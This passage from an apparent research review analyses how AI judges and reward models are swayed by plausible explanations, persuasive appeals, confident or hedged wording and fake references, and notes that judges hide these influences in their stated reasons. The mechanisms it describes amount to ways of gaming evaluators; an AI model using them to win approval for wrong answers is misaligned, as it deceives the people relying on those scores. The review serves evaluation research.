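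A developer could supply part of this information without checking any answers, by counting the strong justifications and putting the figure in the judge's prompt. If a share r of all answers carry strong justifications and 30% of answers are correct, then at most 0.3/r of the justified answers can be correct. The posterior therefore cannot exceed 0.3 when r is 1, and it is below the threshold of 0.5 whenever r is above 0.6. When r is lower, the count is not enough. A rate of 0.38 fits the Sender in the training data, whose strong justifications warrant a posterior of 0.63, but it also fits a Sender that strongly justifies 38% of its correct answers and 38% of its wrong ones, whose justifications warrant a posterior of 0.3. The developer would have to check some of the answers to tell the two apart.

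## How a plausible explanation shifts a verdict

The judge in the programming case could not check the code, so it had to rely on the justification alone. Many real judges can check an answer against something, which might limit how much a justification for a wrong answer misleads them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about images that the judge could see.

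### The JUPE experiment

The JUPE benchmark keeps the image, question and answer fixed and varies only the explanation. Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Each judge then saw the image, question and answer, usually with an explanation of 80 to 100 words but never with a reference answer. It chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the two negative verdicts counted as rejection.

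GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the explanations. For a plain justification, it gave reasons for the given answer after the fact. A reasoning trace was the text it produced along with the answer. For deliberate persuasion, it rewrote that trace using one of 41 techniques, such as complimenting the reader, citing evidence or making threats.

The 14 judges came from the Gemini, GPT, Gemma, Qwen and InternVL families. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when the answers came without an explanation. That rate fell by 12.7 points with plain justifications, 13.8 with reasoning traces and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion. It fell by about 20 points with each type of explanation for the eight open-weight judges. For the six proprietary judges, it fell by between 4 and 13 points in four cases and rose in the other two.

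Explanations also changed confident verdicts. Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" accepted it 36–39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, and called it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. Some verdicts would have changed anyway because the order of the four options was random. With an empty explanation, made up of generic phrases about careful visual analysis, judges accepted the answer 10% of the time and called it "definitely correct" 7% of the time.

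### Threshold and discriminability

Judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without an explanation. Fewer rejections of both right and wrong answers could mean that the judges had become better at recognising right answers or just more lenient. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, can distinguish between the two.

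The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of apparent support. Right answers have more on average, but some wrong answers have more than some right ones. In the simplest version, the support for right answers and the support for wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, and the judge accepts an answer when its support exceeds a threshold, c.

Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. With a d′ of 2 and a threshold midway between the curves, it classifies 84% of each kind correctly. The threshold is measured from that midpoint, and a negative value means the judge leans towards acceptance.

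Both quantities follow from the two rejection rates:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Without explanations, z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With plain justifications, z(0.297) = −0.533 and z(0.126) = −1.146, so d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The table uses the same formulas on the average rates in every condition, including the one with a mismatched explanation, where the judge saw the reasoning trace for a different question in the same domain.

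| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.84 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.88 | 0.63 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.84 | 0.62 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | −0.39 | 0.56 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.38 | 0.56 |

The threshold moves a long way and discriminability (d′) hardly changes. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they computed both measures for each judge before averaging. With plain justifications, the average threshold fell by 0.39 and average d′ rose by 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to +0.26. That interval allows a modest gain or a modest loss, so the experiment doesn't rule out that explanations carry some information.

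With explanations, the judges accepted more right answers only because they accepted more answers overall, including wrong ones. Suppose a judge had instead become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while keeping its threshold at −0.46. To reject only 12.6% of the right answers, as the real judges did, it would need a d′ of about 1.37. It would then reject 59% of the wrong answers, compared with 29.7% for the real judges.

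A judge may require less support when an explanation is present, or the explanation may add the same amount of apparent support to every answer. The rates can't be used to tell which happened, because the formulas give the same c and d′ either way. The second possibility closely resembles the behavior of the reward model described earlier, which added about 2.8 points to the score of any answer with a strong justification.

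### Why overall accuracy hides the loss

In the main set, adding plain justifications reduces the number of wrong answers an average judge catches from about 41 to 29 of 96, and raises the number of right answers it accepts from about 64 to 73 of 84. The judge loses about 12 correct verdicts on wrong answers but gains about 9 on right ones, so its accuracy falls only from about 58% to 57%. For Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points while its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

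Whether explanations raise or lower the judge's accuracy, and by how much, depends on the share of answers that are right. If 30% were right, as in the programming case, and the rejection rates stayed the same, explanations would lower accuracy from 53% to 47%. If 70% were right, they would raise it from 66% to 70%, even though the judge would miss the same share of wrong answers as in the 30% case. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore conclude that explanations help.

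Explanations would also mislead someone who uses the judge to estimate how good a model is. GPT-5.4 mini answered 47% of these questions correctly. The average judge approved 67% of its answers when they came without explanations and 78% when they came with plain justifications, so the model would seem to have improved by more than 11 points even though its answers were the same.

The judges were too lenient from the start. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wrong to right answers, divided by d′. For this set, with a d′ of 0.54, it is about +0.25. The judges' threshold began at −0.46, and the explanations lowered it further. In the programming case, where 70% of answers are wrong, a judge with the same d′ would need a threshold of about +1.6.

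### What the judges respond to

The two controls show that adding text alone does not win approval. Empty explanations made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and mismatched ones made them reject more than half of the right answers. The judges evidently read the explanation and notice when it is unrelated to the answer, but they seem to be much worse at noticing when it is unrelated to the image.

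Persuasive language made no difference on average. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added beyond describing the evidence, and the ratings had zero correlation with how much each technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats were rated highest and dense information lowest, but they lowered rejections by nearly the same amount, 15.2 and 14.4 points. The most effective techniques also differed between judges, so a Sender could not easily find one that worked on all of them.

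The judges used the images. When the researchers replaced them with blank ones, the judges' sensitivity (d′) fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation. Persuasive explanations also swayed judges on questions they could answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly and, without explanations, rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive explanations lowered this to 77%. The drop was smaller than on the main set, so knowing the answer helps, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 correctly and its rejection rate still fell by about 6 points.

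The result also held on a new set of 240 answers about everyday scenes, half of them wrong, which Cai and colleagues built with explanations from Grok 4.6. Plain justifications lowered the share of wrong answers rejected from 73.0% to 57.5%. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object the answer named, the share fell to 50.3%. The box showed only where that object was, and it was accurate even when the object was the wrong answer.

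Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted persuasion on the main set. With plain justifications, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 67.7% of wrong answers, up from 61.5%. Its threshold moved slightly towards rejection, by about the same amount with plausible explanations as with empty ones, so the support that the plausible explanations gave the answer apparently had no effect.

GPT-5.6 Luna came closer to being informed by the explanations. With them, it rejected 38.5% of the wrong answers, up from 28.1%, and 16.7% of the right ones, down from 22.6%, which raised its d′ by 0.50. But d′ also rose by 0.29 with empty explanations, so part of the gain did not come from their content. On the everyday scenes, Luna behaved more like the others and rejected fewer answers of both kinds. Skill at the questions does not explain its resistance either, since Luna answered only 47% of the main set correctly,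 while Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% correctly and still lost 7.6 points.

The experiment may understate the problem because it usually presented the answer and the explanation as separate fields, whereas a normal response runs them together. When the researchers merged the two for six open-weight judges, the ratings of wrong answers rose by between 20% and 23% of the scale, instead of about 14%. But the experiment may also overstate the problem, because the researchers set the proprietary models to their lowest level of reasoning, and a judge that reasoned more about the image might do better.

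### Adding a warning to the prompt

Cai and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges that were reading persuasive explanations.

| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no added sentence | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
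| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The best instruction recovered 6 of the nearly 16 points lost, and the two plain warnings recovered about 1 each. The instruction to be conservative mostly moved the threshold back. Calculated from the average rates, the threshold (c) rose from −0.95 to −0.79, while sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

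Gemma 3-12B shows this most clearly. The instruction raised its rejection rate from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers, but also from 9.8% to 24.8% for right answers, and its d′ stayed at 0.64. The same instruction slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rejection rate for wrong answers. A developer would therefore have to test such an instruction on the judge they plan to use and count right and wrong answers separately.

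### Rhetoric in wrong mathematics

Earlier work found that rhetoric raises scores, though by small amounts. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to questions from six mathematics benchmarks. People checked the solutions, and 14 AI judges scored them from 0 to 5, first unchanged and then with a persuasive remark inserted. The judges are old by now. The newest is GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, and the others include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and models from the Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

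The remarks made seven kinds of appeal: consistency (with the judge's earlier verdicts), reciprocity (fair treatment in return for the author's effort), identity (the judge's role as a lover of logic), authority (an expert's approval), flattery, majority (what most people think), and pity. Detailed results cover four judges on six benchmarks, or 24 cases for each appeal. Hwang and colleagues averaged only the cases in which the score rose. The last column averages their published changes over all 24.

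| Appeal | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

Appeals to pity and to the majority lowered scores overall. Across all seven, the average change was about +1%, or 0.04 points on the five-point scale, and even the consistency appeal was worth only about 0.11 points. GPT-4o's score fell in 28 of its 42 cases. The judges' larger error was there before anyone tried to persuade them, since they had already given these wrong solutions between 2.6 and 4.4 points on average. (Some of that may be fair credit for partly correct work.)

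Combining appeals had a larger effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, consistency and identity appeals together raised scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the benchmark. In a pairwise test with the same judge, adding a consistency appeal to one of two solutions raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, but the test had only 100 questions, so the difference could partly be chance.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not substantially safer. The appeals swayed Llama 3.1 70B more often than the 8B version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. JUPE's results are somewhat more encouraging, since the largest model in each of its three open-weight families lost the fewest points under plain justifications. Qwen3-VL lost 40, 23 and 18 points at 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Gemma 3's losses rose before they fell, at 17, 25 and 10 points for 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

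The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the mathematics experiment, the judge always saw a complete worked solution, so it had a plausible case for the answer before any rhetoric was added. JUPE includes a condition with no explanation, and most of the effect comes from adding a plain justification to it. For six open-weight judges, adding that justification raised the rating of wrong answers by 14% of the scale, which would be 0.7 points out of 5. The tasks and judges differ, so the comparison is rough, but adding rhetoric to an argument seems to affect the rating far less than providing an argument in the first place.

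### Whether the judge's written reasons reveal the influence

A developer might hope to catch these effects by reading the judge's stated reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, using irrelevant labels. Six judges compared pairs of answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and gave a short reason for each choice. The researchers then swapped the labels.

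On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, GPT-4o chose a given answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but it never mentioned the date in its reasons. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the gap was 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern in two judges.

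Gemma 3-27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions on the Reddit questions, where the date appeared in 46% and 57% of their reasons, respectively, though their verdicts still followed it in about a third of cases. On creative writing, it appeared in 0% and 5% of their reasons, so a model that gives honest reasons on one task may not do so on another. Mention rates were close to zero almost everywhere for labels about who had written the answer, including claims of expertise.

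These reasons were brief, and a longer reasoning trace might reveal more. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked at traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of three judges that labelled 1,520 responses safe or unsafe. In some runs, the prompt included a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to that model being released to millions of users.

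The judges became somewhat more lenient. The largest shift was on borderline harmful responses, where DeepSeek-R1's rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to wide release. That information should have made a judge stricter if it took consequences into account. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points on two safety benchmarks, depending on the judge and prompt. But their detailed results for those benchmarks average 0.3 to 2.6 points, and on one of the two, some judges became slightly stricter.

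An automatic keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 reasoning traces. As the researchers point out, such a search can miss influence that the judge never puts into words. A count of exactly zero is also odd, because the list included common words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful content. The search may not have worked as intended, so its result is weaker evidence than the experiment with dates.

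A judge's stated reasons can also change when its verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open-weight judges pairs of summaries with the same content, labelling one as a language model's and the other as an older method's. They compared the explanations each judge wrote with false labels and with no labels, using only pairs on which its verdict stayed the same.

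The reported difference between the explanations was about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), which is implausibly high for two defences of the same verdict on the same texts. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the study also defines. Mistral-7B's wording leaned towards the false label in about 43% of cases, compared with 10% or less for three of the five judges.

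Tapwal and colleagues' results for verdicts are harder to interpret. All the movement in the judges' choices went in the direction the labels favoured when the labels were true, but almost none did when they were reversed. A judge that relied on the labels would have followed the false ones too, so any label may instead have pushed the judges towards the same summary. The paper gives no confidence intervals that would help to settle this.

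The researchers had more success when they required a judge to write notes with quotations and then score from those notes alone. When they revealed the true labels after a verdict based on false ones, ordinary judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, while judges that scored from notes did so in 5% to 22%. The judges that used notes were more stable partly because they declared ties in most comparisons, which was correct here because the summaries had the same content.

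Simply asking for reasoning before the verdict did not have this effect. In the mathematics experiment, step-by-step reasoning tended to make Qwen 2.5 14B more susceptible, because the model worked the persuasive remarks into its own argument. In JUPE, plain justifications raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by 11.5% of the scale when the judges reasoned first and by 14.1% when they did not. But when they reasoned first, the judges also rated wrong answers higher before seeing any explanation, at 62% instead of 56%. With a plain justification, the ratings were therefore about 73% with reasoning and 70% without.

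## Confident tone in reward models

Rhetoric added little to the effect of a plain explanation on the JUPE judges. Reward models, however, respond strongly to how certain an answer sounds. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models the same wrong answer with and without a hedge, or expression of doubt. All five usually scored the unhedged version higher.

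### When confidence is evidence

A Sender's confidence is evidence only if the Sender tends to be more confident when it is right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on four-option multiple-choice questions. Most of the prompts asked the models to express their certainty. Emphatic answers, such as "I'm certain it's...", were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. Emphatic wording was therefore some evidence that an answer was right, though nearly half of the emphatic answers were wrong.

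A Sender that seeks approval has a reason to overstate its confidence. Among people, reputation is one check on this. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research which found that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient. A reward model keeps no record of the Sender's past errors, so a Sender that always sounds certain does not lose credibility for having been wrong before.

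Hedges also need to be on the wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of a model's wrong answers, but only 34% when the researchers hedged only the wrong ones. When the model chose where to hedge, it also hedged some correct answers, and people accepted fewer of those.

### How a taste for certainty gets into the score

A reward model can learn to score emphatic answers higher even if raters have no preference for certainty, just as it learned to score strong justifications higher in the programming case. Suppose again that raters always choose a right answer over a wrong one, and that emphatic answers are right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, as in Zhou and colleagues' test. When the two are compared, only the emphatic answer is right in 0.53 × 0.68, or 36%, of cases, and only the hedged answer is right in 0.47 × 0.32, or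 15%. The emphatic answer therefore wins 71% of the comparisons in which exactly one answer is right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a reward about 0.9 points higher.

Raters may also be biased against hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues examined the preference data behind a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. They conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, but they did not control for answer quality, so raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites other evidence that raters dislike hedges and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text.

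Training data can also push a reward model toward hedged responses. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the chosen responses in one training set happened to contain more hedges than the rejected ones. After the reward model was trained on this set, the correlation between its preference for a response and that response's surplus of hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen responses were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so hedging may not be the only cause.

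Zhou and colleagues then tested the OpenAssistant model itself. They gave it a question asking for the capital of a country, followed by only the opening phrase of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged phrases is much larger than the raters' choices would suggest. If hedging were the model's only input, and hedges occurred independently in the two texts of a pair, the rates in the preference data would produce a gap of only about 0.12 points. The test phrases contained no answer, which made them unlike most of the training data, so their scores may be a poor guide to how the model scores complete responses.

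Plain phrases also beat emphatic ones by 3.2 points, so more assertive text does not always win, possibly because emphasis delays the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracked a reward model's score as it processed "It is Rome" in reply to a question about Italy's capital. The score fell during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome". The one-word answer "Rome" earned the highest final score. If reward models penalize filler, hedges may score lower partly because they are filler too.

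AI judges show the same order of preference. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama-3-8B chose the correct response over a wrong one 7.1% more often when the wrong one contained emphatic wording, and 17.1% more often when it contained hedges. More capable judges were less sensitive to both.

### Confidence stated as a number

Stating confidence as a number lets researchers vary it while changing little else in the wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a line such as "Confidence: 8" to responses from RewardBench, a standard set of preferred and rejected responses. They then compared two versions of each response, one with a number from 7 to 10 and one with a number from 0 to 3. All the reward models they tested favoured the version with the higher number, whether the response was preferred or rejected. The effect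 was weaker when no prompt explained the scale.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to score a preferred response higher when it comes with a high number and a rejected response higher when it comes with a low one. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

Here r̂ is the score of the response without its confidence line, Δ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from an answer that scores one point below.

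The table averages their results over six question sets for Llama-3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.50 means that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

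| Training | Calibration error | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Retrained reward model | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Changed reward | 0.33 | 0.54 |

When training included requests for confidence and the reward model was uncorrected, stated confidence, which had carried little information, lost most of it. With both remedies, the policy mainly learned to state lower numbers. Calibration error fell, but stated confidence was not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones than before reinforcement learning.

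One reason may be that neither remedy checks whether an answer is right. The first relies on which response the data marked as preferred, and the second on the reward model's own score. The second also gives the policy no incentive to report moderate confidence. Because the reward is linear in s, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating 1 when its expected score is above average and 0 when it is below.

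A proper scoring rule avoids this. Suppose a policy states confidence s in its answer and receives reward −(s − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that is right with probability p maximises its expected reward by stating s = p. The rule works only where answers can be checked, because the reward depends on y. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), calibration does not emerge from rewarding correct answers and needs its own training. Even with such training, the confidence that models state on coding problems clusters on a few values that right and wrong answers share.

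### Hedged and direct answers in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested whether the bias persists in stronger reward models. They used three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The questions came from PlausibleQA (general knowledge), BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MMLU (academic subjects). They compared direct answers of the form "The answer is..." with hedged answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

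A reward model that is competent on the questions should rank the four kinds of answer in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

Under this ordering, honest hedging can raise a policy's expected reward. Suppose that hedging lowers the score of a right answer by one point and raises the score of a wrong answer by one point. A policy that is right with probability p then gains (1 − p) − p points on average by hedging, so it should hedge whenever p is below 0.5. If hedging raised the score of a wrong answer by three points, the policy should hedge whenever p is below 0.75. But if the reward model scores direct answers higher whether they are right or wrong, hedging lowers the expected reward at every value of p.

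The reward models mostly behaved in this last way. The table gives simple averages over the four question sets, before and after the correction described below.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong one | Prefers hedged correct answer to direct wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
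| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 |

Before the correction, the models preferred the direct wrong answer in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

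Fein and colleagues write that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. Their figures for individual models show that these are percentage points. Accuracy fell from about 66% to 44%, a relative loss of about a third that left it below chance. On arithmetic, the leaderboard's top model chose a hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one only 27% of the time. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, but it was no better than chance to begin with.

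### Removing the hedging direction

The correction does not retrain the reward model. It changes the list of numbers, called the activations, that the model computes from a response just before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote the same answers in hedged and direct form, using questions that they kept out of the test.
2. They ran both forms through the reward model and recorded the final-layer activations at the last token.
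3. They averaged the activations for each form, subtracted the direct average from the hedged one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that separates hedged from direct text.
4. For each test response with activations h, they removed the part that lies along p, so that h′ = h − (p·h)p.
5. They computed the score from h′ and repeated the comparisons.

Suppose, for example, that a direct answer has activations (0, 2) and its hedged version has (3, 2). If the final layer computes the score as −1 times the first number plus 2 times the second, the direct answer scores 4 and the hedged one scores 1. The hedging direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves both answers with activations (0, 2), so both score 4.

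In the experiment, the correction reduced the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to −0.4. It also made the preference for directness depend more on whether the reward model could answer the question. Before the correction, averaged over all models and question sets, the models preferred the direct form of a correct answer 92% of the time when they ranked the answers correctly and 81% of the time when they did not. Afterward, these figures were 65% and 40%. Most of this change was a general drop in the preference for directness, since the difference between the two cases, measured as d′, rose only from about 0.5 to 0.65.

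The correction barely changed the models' general ability. Mean accuracy on RewardBench2, which covers safety, reasoning and conversation, was 70.1% before and after. The preferred response changed in 257 of the benchmark's comparisons, and GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the previously preferred ones (3.29 versus 2.40 on a ten-point scale).

The correction was less reliable for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues appended a confidence level of "low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and measured how strongly a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. For Skywork's Qwen 8B model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For its Llama 8B model, removing them fully lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and removing half left it unchanged. In that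 model, the directions evidently contained real information as well as bias, so a developer would need questions with known answers to decide how much to remove.

If a reward model no longer penalises hedges, a policy might also exploit it by hedging everything. Fein and colleagues did not test this by training a policy on the corrected scores. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, guards against this kind of exploit by multiplying the reward by about 0.9 for each hedge beyond an allowance, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61%. The penalty counts words such as "possibly" and "appears" whether or not the doubt is warranted, so it brings back a milder form of the original bias against hedging.

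### Biases that resisted the correction

The same method reduced the effect of length. The Allen Institute's model chose correct arithmetic solutions over wrong ones 81% of the time when the correct ones were concise, but only 56% of the time when they were long-winded. The correction raised the 56% to 76%. It also reduced the influence of an answer's position in a list, though only for some models.

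The correction did not fix sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. On questions they could answer, the five models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. On MMLU, the correction lowered this rate for the Allen Institute's model from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 83% to 37%. On arithmetic, its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

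A follow-up test suggests why. A simple classifier could distinguish hedged from direct text using the activations, but its accuracy fell close to chance after the researchers removed a single direction. Even before any removal, it was much worse at distinguishing agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. When the two kinds of agreement have such similar activations, removing one tends to remove the other. Sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models was also hard to correct, and *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that fixing one bias can redirect a policy towards another.

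## Expert authority and fake references

Unlike a confident tone, a reference points the reader to an outside document they can check. But a judge that never looks at the document may still give the answer a higher score because of the reference. Researchers call it authority bias when a judge gives a higher score for cited sources or claimed expertise that add no real support.

### When a reference is evidence

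Suppose the Sender in the programming case writes that a library function returns its results in sorted order, and cites a page of the library's documentation. A reader who looks up the page can check whether it exists and confirms the claim, so the reference works like the test log in the disclosure models. If the reader doesn't look it up, the reference is as easy to fake as the doctor's claim to be the best in the world, because inventing a page title takes no more effort than copying a real one.

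Many readers fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 30% of answers are correct, that every correct answer cites a real page and every wrong one an invented page, and that the reader detects a share k of the invented pages without ever rejecting a real one. Then

P(correct | reference survives the check) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − k)).

With no checking, this stays at 0.3. It reaches 0.5 when k is 4/7, so a Receiver with a threshold of 0.5 must catch at least 57% of invented references before a reference that passes the check justifies approval. Even if this kind of check is perfect, the Sender can still cite a real page that says something else.

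### Two early tests that seem to disagree

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judges that newer models have since replaced. They took 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets and had a language model insert a fake reference (a book, a quotation or a web address) into one answer of each pair. They then measured the robustness rate, the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same answer with and without the reference.

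The judges' verdicts varied somewhat from run to run, so some would have changed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore also measured how often a judge repeated its verdict when nothing had changed.

| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake reference added | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
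| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

With 150 pairs, the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo could be due to chance, but ChatGPT's difference is too large for that. Web addresses affected the verdicts least. In a case study, the judge's explanation included the citations as a reason for its choice, unlike the judges that followed date labels without mentioning them.

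Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They collected web paragraphs that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Adding scientific references to a paragraph had a neutral or negative effect on its win rate. Adding an opening sentence that said the paragraph was about the question raised its win rate substantially.

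The results can both hold partly because a win rate depends on which way verdicts change, while a robustness rate falls with any change, including one against the answer with the reference. If a fake reference turned the verdict toward its answer in 10% of pairs and against it in another 10%, the robustness rate would fall to 80%, but the Sender would gain nothing from the reference.

The tasks also differ. Ye and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two answers, and references may reasonably count as part of an answer's quality. Wan and colleagues asked models to answer a question using only the text provided, so a reference to another document was of little use. They also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, and these ratings bore little relation to which paragraphs swayed the models' answers. How a model grades a text is therefore a poor guide to whether the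 text will sway its answers.

### Newer judges

Fake references still mislead newer models in at least one setting. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model added invented citations, named institutions and scholarly jargon to each wrong answer, while the correct answer stayed plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%. Each judge scored lower on this bias than on any of the other six in the study.

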